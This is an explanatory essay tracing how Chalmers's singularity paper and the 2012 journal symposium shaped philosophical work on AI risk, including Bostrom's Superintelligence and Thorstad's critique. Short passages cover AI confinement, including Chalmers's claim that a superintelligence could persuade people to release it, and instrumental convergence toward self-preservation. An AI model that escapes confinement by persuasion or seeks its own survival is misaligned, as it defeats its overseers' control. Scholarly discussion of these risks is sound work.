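# How Chalmers's singularity paper and the 2012 journal symposium influenced academic philosophy of AI risk

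## Chalmers's argument and the making of the symposium

*The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) is a paper by David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. It is about the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to far-greater-than-human intelligence as each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Chalmers also calls this the "singularity", although other writers use the word for fast technological change in general. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which in 2012 printed 26 commentaries on it, from inside and outside philosophy, along with his reply.

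Few academic philosophers wrote about the intelligence explosion before 2010, and considerably more do now. Chalmers's paper and the symposium are only two of the possible causes, since some academics were already working on the subject and AI advanced a great deal in the same years. The paper's influence should also be assessed separately from that of the commentaries, because a philosopher could take up Chalmers's argument without reading any of the 26 responses to it.

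### Good's argument and its neglect

The basic argument was 45 years old when Chalmers took it up. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could. The better machine could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good took the prospect seriously, writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

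Chalmers thought academics should have found the idea interesting, but mostly they had not. Good was eminent, but few people appreciated his article at the time, and later discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation. Chalmers called academics' resistance "a shame" and guessed that the idea's speculative flavour had put them off.

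Chalmers listed four exceptions in a footnote: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had run related activities more recently. Only Bostrom was working mainly as a philosopher, so the gap was widest in philosophy, though not complete.

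Chalmers did not claim to have discovered the main themes, which he said others had discussed many times. He wanted to examine and perhaps strengthen their foundations, and to bring the themes to the attention of philosophers and scientists. He could have achieved either aim without the other. His reply to the commentators, *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), describes the same two aims, a "more rigorous analytic footing" and a new academic audience.

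### Three premises

The rigour comes mostly from definitions. Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI within centuries (the equivalence premise).
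2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries, allowing an extra century or so.

Every line of the argument carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People might lose interest in building AI+ or forbid it, and an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was against its own interests. If a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be nearly trivial, because it would say only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. On Chalmers's narrower definition,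 someone who thinks that machines cannot become much more intelligent than people still has to reject a premise.

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though far from certain. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would probably not block AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

Chalmers deliberately kept his timeframes loose. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose popular books had made the singularity widely known, expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought the bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put its chance before 2100 at "somewhere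 over one-half". The choice of centuries over decades probably helped the paper with academic readers, because those who found Kurzweil's dates absurd could not dismiss Chalmers's argument on that basis.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with an argument from brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and that humans will be able to emulate it before long. An emulation, he reasons, would behave roughly as a human does and so count as AI. He also offers an argument from evolution, which he later treated as secondary.

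Several well-known objections to AI seem to apply to Chalmers's argument, and he answers most of them by defining AI and intelligence broadly. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human thought exceeds what an ordinary computer can do. Chalmers replies that an AI in his sense need not be a computer at all. If the brain exploits some unusual physical process, an artificial system could exploit it too. John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a perfect imitation of human behaviour might still lack a mind. Chalmers replies that he uses "intelligence" to refer only to behaviour, since machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. The remaining objection is that something non-physical drives behaviour and resists emulation. Chalmers, who holds a milder form of dualism about consciousness,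 sees little evidence for this view but does not regard the matter as settled.

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers gave what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates" for progress in simulation. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 scientists would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century for any remaining internal structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

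Emulation does much less to support the extension premise, which requires an *extendible* method of making AI, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers observes, getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same defect, because past a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, since engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm that already works. Chalmers argues that even if emulation came first, it would speed up the search for an extendible method. For example, emulated brains could run on faster hardware, or researchers could experiment on them.

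### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise is a more exact form of Good's argument. AI₁ is the first AI+, and AI₀ is its creator, human or machine. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some margin, which Chalmers writes as δ. As the more intelligent designer, AI₁ should be able to design something better than AI₀ could. Since AI₀ could design AI₁, AI₁ should be able to design something better than itself, again by at least δ. Absent defeaters it will do so, and the same reasoning applies to AI₂, AI₃ and every later machine, so after enough steps there is AI++.

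Most of this follows from the definitions. The one substantial assumption about design is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He identified it as the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one for opponents to challenge.

Chalmers's argument depends on the gains in intelligence not shrinking too quickly from one generation of machines to the next. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level. It takes 49 generations to pass a hundredfold gain, which Chalmers uses as an example of superintelligence. If the gains instead halve each time (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), a case he also raises, every machine is still more intelligent than its creator. But however long the series continues,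 no machine is more than about 21% above the starting level (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on).

The two cases are hard to tell apart at the beginning. Both start with a 10% gain, and after three generations the totals are 33% and 18%. Whether an explosion is under way depends on how the size of the gains changes from one generation to the next, so seeing a machine design a better machine would not settle the question.

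Chalmers offers some reasons for optimism about the thesis. Fairly small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in results. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. He adds that the argument requires the thesis to hold only for one type of system that humans can build, and only for a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred.

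The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. If it succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios become equal steps. Chalmers accepts this and requires a scale that fits ordinary judgements well enough for "far greater than human" to keep its usual meaning. Ordinary judgements may not be precise enough to select such a scale.

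### The argument without intelligence

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that one scale could measure both humans and machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument in terms of particular capacities. It requires a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. Humans must be able to create a system with more G than they have, and some capacity H that people care about must rise when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability, and H some kind of reasoning. If these conditions hold and there are no defeaters, both G and H will explode.

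In the formal version, Chalmers defines G′ as the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. The argument requires that humans' G′ exceed their G, and that among the systems descended from us, any proportional increase in G produce at least an equal proportional increase in G′. If the first machine has δ times our level of G, the *n*th has at least δⁿ times our level. The link between G and H can be much weaker. For example, if a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, and G grows by 10% a generation, the rise in H takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold rise in G alone.

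After the restatement, an opponent can no longer dismiss the argument simply by denying that intelligence exists. But the conclusion now depends more on how strongly different abilities are correlated, which Chalmers treats as an open question. An explosion in programming ability is of limited interest if scientific ability, or the capacity to wage war or make peace, does not rise with it. He sums up the analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", where manifestation means that no defeater intervenes, so a sceptic can specify which of the three will fail.

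Well over half of the paper covers other topics. Chalmers asks how to design AI so that the outcome is good, and considers both giving machines suitable values and confining early systems to a simulated world. He concludes that confinement would not hold an AI++, which could persuade people to release it, but might still make the early stages safer. The longest part is about uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. He asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person, and concludes that the safest method is to replace the brain piece by piece.

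### From the 2009 talk to the 2016 book

By his own account, Chalmers began thinking about the intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana. He argued on Australian television in 1996 that such an explosion was possible, and a year later found the word "singularity" on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who later argued for designing provably "friendly" machines. He published no paper on the subject until an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit led him to return to it. The Singularity Institute organised the summit, and Chalmers cited the institute's workshops as an example of discussion outside the universities. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) announced the meeting for 3 and 4 October in New York.

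Chalmers spoke on the first day. David Wood, who was in the audience, calls him the star speaker in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009). The talk differed somewhat from the later paper. According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), he rejected brain emulation as the route to superintelligent AI and proposed evolving programs inside a simulation. The paper bases much of its case for human-level AI on emulation and uses the simulated world mainly as a safety measure.

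He then presented the material at universities, including New York University, the Australian National University and Oxford. The Center for Consciousness Studies' programme for *Toward a Science of Consciousness* (2010), a large biennial conference in Tucson, Arizona, lists his keynote on 15 April under the paper's eventual title. The physicist Uziel Awret writes in his *Introduction* (2012) to the symposium that he and Chalmers agreed at the closing party on 17 April that the talk would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. On 10 May Chalmers lectured at Oxford, at an event that the Oxford Martin School's *The Singularity* (2010) lists as a joint project of Bostrom's institute and the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics. A draft was online by 19 May. In the blog post announcing it, quoted by the blog Integral Options (2010), Chalmers described himself as "still an amateur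 on these topics".

The journal published the paper later that year, in volume 17, and Awret became guest editor of the symposium. He invited some commentaries and accepted others from submissions, and he reports that there were enough for two issues. The first, volume 19, numbers 1–2, came out in 2012 with his introduction and thirteen commentaries. Numbers 7–8 followed later that year with the other thirteen and Chalmers's reply. In his introduction, Awret places a commentary by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, in the first issue, but it appeared in the second.

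Chalmers was co-chair of the Tucson conference's programme committee, and Anthony Freeman of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* was also a member, so the paper had a friendly venue from the start. Three of the six people whom Chalmers thanks for comments on the paper (Shulman, Marcus Hutter and Drew McDermott) went on to write commentaries. The symposium's twenty-six responses are therefore stronger evidence that a well-known philosopher and an energetic editor could gather contributors than that philosophers at large had become interested.

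The pages on uploading in Chalmers's paper became a chapter, *Mind Uploading* (2014), in a collection about uploaded and machine minds. Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher, later combined the two special issues into one book, *The Singularity* (2016), which Awret edited and which opens with Chalmers's paper.

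## Citations in Bostrom's Superintelligence and other academic work

Academics may cite a work as background, to direct readers to an introduction or a particular fact, or they may build on its argument or dispute it. A background citation shows little more than that the author knew of the work and thought it worth mentioning. Influence is easier to see when an author builds on or disputes the argument, because the author's own reasoning would probably have been different without it.

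*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, cites Chalmers's paper as background and refers readers to it for a fuller review. The philosopher David Thorstad, by contrast, has disputed Chalmers's argument in detail. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known philosophical book on the subject, Bostrom asks what would follow if machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, and how people might keep control of them. He cites fairly minor parts of Chalmers's paper in chapters 2 and 14.

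### Chalmers and the symposium in Bostrom's notes

In Chapter 1, Bostrom leaves Chalmers out of his history of the idea. He suggests that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of an intelligence explosion, and credits the writer Vernor Vinge and then Kurzweil with popularizing the "singularity". He avoids the word because people have used it in so many senses and because of its "techno-utopian connotations".

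Chapter 2 introduces recursive self-improvement, the repeated redesign behind Chalmers's amplification premise. Bostrom cites Good's 1965 article and a paper by Yudkowsky for this idea, rather than Chalmers. The book's index also lists no mention of Chalmers in chapter 4 or its notes, where Bostrom presents his own model of how quickly an intelligence explosion would unfold.

In the main text of chapter 2, Bostrom names Chalmers and Moravec as having argued from evolution that human-level AI is feasible within this century, and then criticises the argument. In chapter 14, a note on races between rival AI projects repeats Chalmers's report of his discussion at West Point. Bostrom takes the report second-hand, quoting a 2010 paper by Shulman.

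Another note in chapter 2 cites "The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and Chalmers, which argues that objects such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind. Bostrom mentions it only to say he takes no position on the question. A simple count of appearances of Chalmers's name would include this note, although it has nothing to do with the singularity.

The bibliography of *Superintelligence* lists only one of the symposium's 26 commentaries, which Bostrom co-wrote. He cites other work by several of the commentators, including Hanson, Hutter, Kurzweil, the writer Pamela McCorduck and the roboticist Murray Shanahan, but not their commentaries. Bostrom discusses confining AI in chapter 9, but the bibliography also omits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's commentary on that subject.

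In the acknowledgements, however, Bostrom thanks Chalmers for extensive discussions, along with several of the commentators, including Hanson, Hutter, Yampolskiy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He adds that the book had too many influences to document fully. Some ideas from the symposium may therefore have reached him in conversation, but he thanks more than fifty other people in the same sentence, and some of those he thanks had been talking with him about AI for years.

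### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's version of the evolutionary argument has two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence, and the second is that if evolution could do so, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Engineers can plan and evolution cannot, so engineers should be able to achieve what evolution did. Moravec made a similar argument in 1976, comparing AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Bostrom's book and his symposium paper both credit Chalmers with the view that AI is feasible within this century. This is close to Chalmers's personal estimate but somewhat stronger than his argument, which allows centuries.

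Chalmers recognised that someone might resist the argument by saying that evolution had needed enormous luck. In their symposium paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain that this possibility is difficult to rule out because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because certain facts must hold before anyone can exist to observe them.

Suppose simple life arises on a billion planets. In one universe, intelligence evolves easily and appears on half of them. In another, it requires an extremely unlikely coincidence and appears on only one. In both universes, every intelligent species that studies its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, because a planet where it never evolved has no one to look. A species therefore cannot tell from its own existence which universe it lives in. Shulman and Bostrom consider a far more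 extreme "hard" case, in which intelligence evolves on one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Most traits do not have this problem. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats and other animals use to find their way by sound. Humans could have existed on a planet without it. If echolocation occurs either on 1% of planets like Earth or on all of them, finding it here multiplies the odds in favor of the second possibility by 100.

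#### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that Chalmers and Moravec had not distinguished. The first is that evolution's success shows that designing intelligence is not too hard, so engineers will probably find some way to do it. The second is that engineers could repeat evolution by running evolutionary algorithms (programs that generate variants, test them and keep the best) on fast enough computers.

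The second argument requires an estimate of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom start from roughly 10¹⁹ insects and generously give each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. Adding other animals brings the total to about 10²⁵ neurons. To simulate a billion years of their activity in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time. If each neuron is simulated with a very simple model that needs 1,000 operations per second, the computer must perform 10³⁷ operations per second. Their full range, which allows for cruder and more detailed models, is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴.

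The most powerful supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. Computer speed had recently been increasing tenfold about every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would add fifteen powers of ten and only just reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could surely search more efficiently than evolution, which was not directed at intelligence and involved much selection for other traits, such as immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by five powers of ten or twenty-five, and they doubted that this version of the argument would succeed.

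Both versions also assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, and the selection effect casts doubt on that assumption. If intelligence evolves on only one in a vast number of planets, engineers who simulated a single planet's history would almost certainly not produce it.

#### How much of the argument survives

Philosophers disagree about how to reason about selection effects. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, each in a numbered room. One of them learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

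On the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random sample from all the people created. After heads everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so learning that she is in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times more likely than tails. On the *self-indication assumption*, her existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Before she learns her room number, this makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads. The two effects cancel, so she ends up with even odds.

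The self-indication assumption strongly supports easy evolution, because easy evolution means more observers. In the extreme case above, this support would outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some readers will object to drawing so strong a conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. The self-sampling assumption gives no such support, so anyone who prefers it has to look at the details of Earth's history.

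Observers will always find intelligence in their own ancestry, but this selection effect does not require intelligence to evolve in other branches of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately, as did crows and elephants. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that these abilities are probably not very hard to evolve from a primitive nervous system. The evidence does not show how hard it is to evolve the nervous system itself, which the common ancestor already had, or to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's.

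The timing of human evolution provides another clue. Suppose intelligence required several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps in time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*, so the more steps there are, the later the last one tends to come on the few planets where all of them succeed. On the estimates Shulman and Bostrom use, humans appeared after four-fifths of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years, with about 1.1 billion remaining. With seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early (0.8⁷). With twenty, about 1% would. It is therefore very unlikely that human evolution depended on hundreds of such steps, though it could have depended on a few.

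Shulman and Bostrom criticize Chalmers's evolutionary argument but also repair part of it. They conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". The self-indication assumption supports it strongly, and the self-sampling assumption perhaps moderately. They think evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

#### The version in the book

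Much of this material reappears in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom reprints the computing estimate almost word for word in a box, replacing the original Japanese supercomputer with a newer Chinese one. He explains the selection effect with a smaller number. If intelligence evolves on one planet in 10³⁰, engineers might have to run about 10³⁰ simulations of evolution before one succeeded. Two notes cite the symposium paper for the details.

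The book is more negative about evolutionary arguments than the paper is. Bostrom leaves out the coin toss and the two assumptions, and mentions the evidence from separately evolved intelligence only in passing, as something that can "partially circumvent" the problem. He concludes that, without further work, we can learn little from evolutionary arguments about how hard human-level AI is to build or when it will arrive. He quotes Moravec and argues directly against him, adding in a note that Chalmers makes a similar argument.

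The symposium's clearest contribution to *Superintelligence* is therefore several pages of analysis that Bostrom and Shulman had published there. Chalmers's paper gave them an occasion to write the analysis and a recent statement of the argument to criticise. They thank him for comments, along with audiences at the Australian National University and at a 2010 conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, so they were presenting the work within months of his draft. But the argument was secondary for Chalmers, whose main case for human-level AI rested on brain emulation. On emulation, Bostrom relies mostly on his 2008 technical report with Anders Sandberg, an Oxford colleague.

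### Citation counts and reprints

The Australian National University's research portal, using data from the research analytics service SciVal, lists 427 citations for Chalmers's paper, a high number for a philosophy paper. The count covers only the target article. A fair comparison with the commentaries would need figures from the same database, since databases differ in which journals and books they include. Bostrom's bibliography does allow a comparison within a single source, and it lists the target article and one of the 26 commentaries.

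The total counts passing mentions and detailed criticisms equally, and it combines citations from philosophy with those from computer science and other fields. A philosopher who cites the paper's long discussion of uploading adds to the total even without having a view about the intelligence explosion.

The portal's abstract makes the stronger claim that Chalmers's paper is widely discussed and has encouraged philosophers of mind to take transhumanism, uploading and the singularity "more seriously", but it offers no evidence of this influence. It also calls the text a "chapter", so someone probably wrote the abstract to introduce a reprint, where praise is normal.

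The reprints brought the paper to new readers, but three of their editors had been involved in the symposium. The writer Damien Broderick, who had written one of the commentaries, co-edited *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), which includes Chalmers's pages on uploading. The philosopher Susan Schneider, who had co-written another, included the singularity paper in the second edition of her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2016). Awret, the symposium's guest editor, put together the other 2016 reprint. Their choices are therefore better evidence of how the symposium's participants valued the paper than of its reputation elsewhere.

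Encyclopedia entries on the ethics of AI, including the one in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, also cite the paper. These are background citations, but they matter because students and philosophers from other areas often start with such entries. The entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* on the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, cites both Chalmers's paper and Shulman and Bostrom's response to it.

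### What came before and alongside

Concern about intelligent machines is much older than Chalmers's paper, and none of these citations shows that academics would have ignored the intelligence explosion without him. The *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a list of works that discuss the danger at length, begins with an 1863 newspaper article by the novelist Samuel Butler and includes a lecture that Good gave in 1959. In his notes to chapter 1, Bostrom cites later worries from the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960, from Good, who in 1970 called for an association to deal with the dangers, and from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1984.

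Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, and had developed his method, well before Chalmers returned to the singularity in 2009. His article "How Long Before Superintelligence?" dates from 1998, and by 2003 he had published papers on existential risk and on the ethics of advanced AI. His book on observation selection effects, *Anthropic Bias* (2002), supplied much of the theory for his contribution to the symposium.

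The ideas most important to the later part of *Superintelligence* also come from Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will". It was published in 2012, the year of the symposium, in a special issue of the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines* on the theory of AI. In Chapter 7 of the book, which has the same title, Bostrom defends the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and the *instrumental convergence thesis*, that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Together they suggest that a superintelligence could be dangerous without anyone having intended it, whereas Chalmers's argument concerns whether superintelligence will arrive at all.

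*Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of scientific and philosophical papers on the same subject that Springer published in 2012, competed with the symposium. Bostrom's bibliography lists three of its chapters but only one symposium paper, which was his own. Reviewing *Superintelligence* in *Futures*, Brundage (2015) described earlier work on long-term AI risk as mostly conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. He gave the Springer collection as an example of an edited volume and did not mention the symposium. The omission is weak evidence because he was only giving examples, but it is consistent with Bostrom's bibliography.

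The two collections were connected. Eric Steinhart, one of the Springer volume's four editors, wrote a commentary for the symposium, and the chapter in which Muehlhauser and Salamon refer readers to Chalmers appeared in the Springer volume. Chalmers may therefore be indirectly responsible for some of that volume's influence.

Bostrom would very probably have written a book about superintelligence without Chalmers's paper, and he would still have had to answer Moravec's evolutionary argument. Chalmers may have mattered more to philosophers with no earlier connection to the subject. Because he had written about superintelligence, a referee might have given a paper on it a fairer reading, or a supervisor might have let a student work on it, but citation counts would not show either effect.

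## How later philosophers tested the argument

In the 2012 symposium, the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the amplification premise, the step from AI+ to AI++. He called the argument unsound because each gain in intelligence might be exponentially smaller than the one before, and such a series approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because every machine exceeds its creator by at least the margin δ. A critic can still deny that each machine will be able to build the next, but Chalmers thought McDermott's formal point gave no reason to do so. Chalmers's reply answers the logical objection, but it does not establish that real machines would keep improving by at least δ.

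McDermott also objected that no method of improving AI works without limit. Chalmers answered that he needed an extendible method only to get from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to discover new methods. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible. But he thought speed and numbers alone could produce something very close to it, even if humans are near the limit of what any algorithm allows. For example, a being might do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project.

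Chalmers found it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might largely determine the prospects for a singularity. Sceptics who examined his argument in detail attacked other parts of it. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create machines that exceed the limits of ordinary computation. Chalmers replied that AI++ need not exceed those limits, because the range of intelligence within them is enormous.

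At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered a sharper test of the thesis. The teacher suggested that Good's reasoning would predict a "teaching explosion" if a "superteacher" could teach people to be even better teachers. Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he thought the brain's capacity would eventually limit the gains. Someone who accepts Good's argument but rejects this parody has to explain why proportionality would hold for designing AI when it fails for teaching.

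### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Twelve years after the symposium, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gave the thesis the attention Chalmers had wanted. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he treats Chalmers and Bostrom as the leading philosophical defenders of the hypothesis that an intelligence explosion will occur. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper online in May 2024 and in its 2025 volume.

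Thorstad cites the symposium issue and five of its commentaries, but mostly sets their objections aside. Chris Nunn, Francis Heylighen and Jesse Prinz had questioned the concept of general intelligence or its use in this debate, and Arkady Plotnitsky had doubted that human-level AI was near. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that the concept and its use are sound and that human-level AI is near, and questions the growth assumptions instead. He does not cite McDermott, whose objection is the closest to his own. The commentaries affected his reasoning much less than Chalmers's paper, which made the argument he was answering.

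He challenges the strong claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. Fast growth at the start would not be enough to make this claim true. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

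Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

1. **Burden of proof.** Sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that it starts with a low probability, and only strong evidence should raise it much.
2. **Ideas become harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad attributes this to the problems and not to the people working on them, so AI researchers would face it too.
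3. **Bottlenecks.** One slow component can hold back a whole process. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time but cannot shorten the rest, the program runs only ten times faster.
4. **Physical constraints.** The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
5. **Weak returns to computing power.** Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

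Some of these reasons count more heavily against Chalmers than others. He classes resource limits as defeaters, so a shortage of energy or money could stop an intelligence explosion without refuting his conclusion. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is more damaging, because a designer who is 10% more intelligent might then produce less than a 10% improvement, which would make the proportionality thesis false.

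The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the evidence about computing power depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so linear progress in rating is exponential progress in odds. Thorstad partly anticipates this reply by inviting his opponents to offer a measure that shows exponential growth. But he also asks them to explain why more intelligence on that measure would make a system proportionately better at design, and it is not obvious that better odds of winning at chess would do this.

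### Turing and the average person

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this comparison considers only one moment in history, and a favourable one. When computing was new, the easy discoveries were still available and few bottlenecks had appeared. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall.

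Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers has a version of the argument that does not rely on intelligence, so he could restate the comparison in terms of design ability alone. But then the gap between Turing and an average person no longer looks small, and it is not clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

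The point about history is somewhat overstated, because Chalmers needs proportionality to last for perhaps a hundred generations, not indefinitely. Even so, one example from the 1940s is very little evidence for that. The confusion between intelligence and design ability is harder to fix, because the example doesn't show how much better the machine was at design than its designer.

### Bostrom's model of recalcitrance

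In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the speed of an intelligence explosion with a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for a given gain in intelligence. Suppose a machine does most of the design work itself, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the optimization power. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also halves whenever intelligence doubles, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and would become infinite after 18 months.

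Thorstad mainly objects that Bostrom gives too little evidence that recalcitrance would be low or falling. Some of Bostrom's reasons are plausible but modest, such as giving a machine more to read. Thorstad notes that humanity already has the whole Library of Congress, which "has only taken us so far". Other reasons, such as the possibility that one software insight will be enough, seem to him to restate the hope of an explosion without supporting it.

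To argue for falling recalcitrance, Bostrom appeals to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, each doubling adds twice as much as the one before, so recalcitrance must be halving. Thorstad answers that intelligence has not doubled along with hardware. He adds that the effort was not constant, because sustaining Moore's law took eighteen times as much research by 2014 as in 1971.

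The increase in effort matters less than Thorstad suggests. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies transistor counts by about three million. If research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, the effort needed for each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom defines recalcitrance by the effort needed for a fixed gain, so recalcitrance measured in transistors fell steeply, and his formula would still give hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's case therefore depends mostly on his claim that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence, which is much harder to dispute.

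### A weaker hypothesis and a growth model

*Rebooting the Singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, defends the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical criticism. When Kirk-Giannini announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, it was an unpublished draft that they hoped to place in a journal.

They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly argues that automating AI research would make progress much faster than it is now, and treats as a separate question whether progress would then keep accelerating.

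The dangers Ord describes show why even a limited speed-up might be concerning. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. Each new model could be a larger jump, leaving less chance to learn from the harms of intermediate ones. A lead of a few months over a rival could also become decisive. The abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position, describing the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable and rapid, safety-relevant self-improvement as credible.

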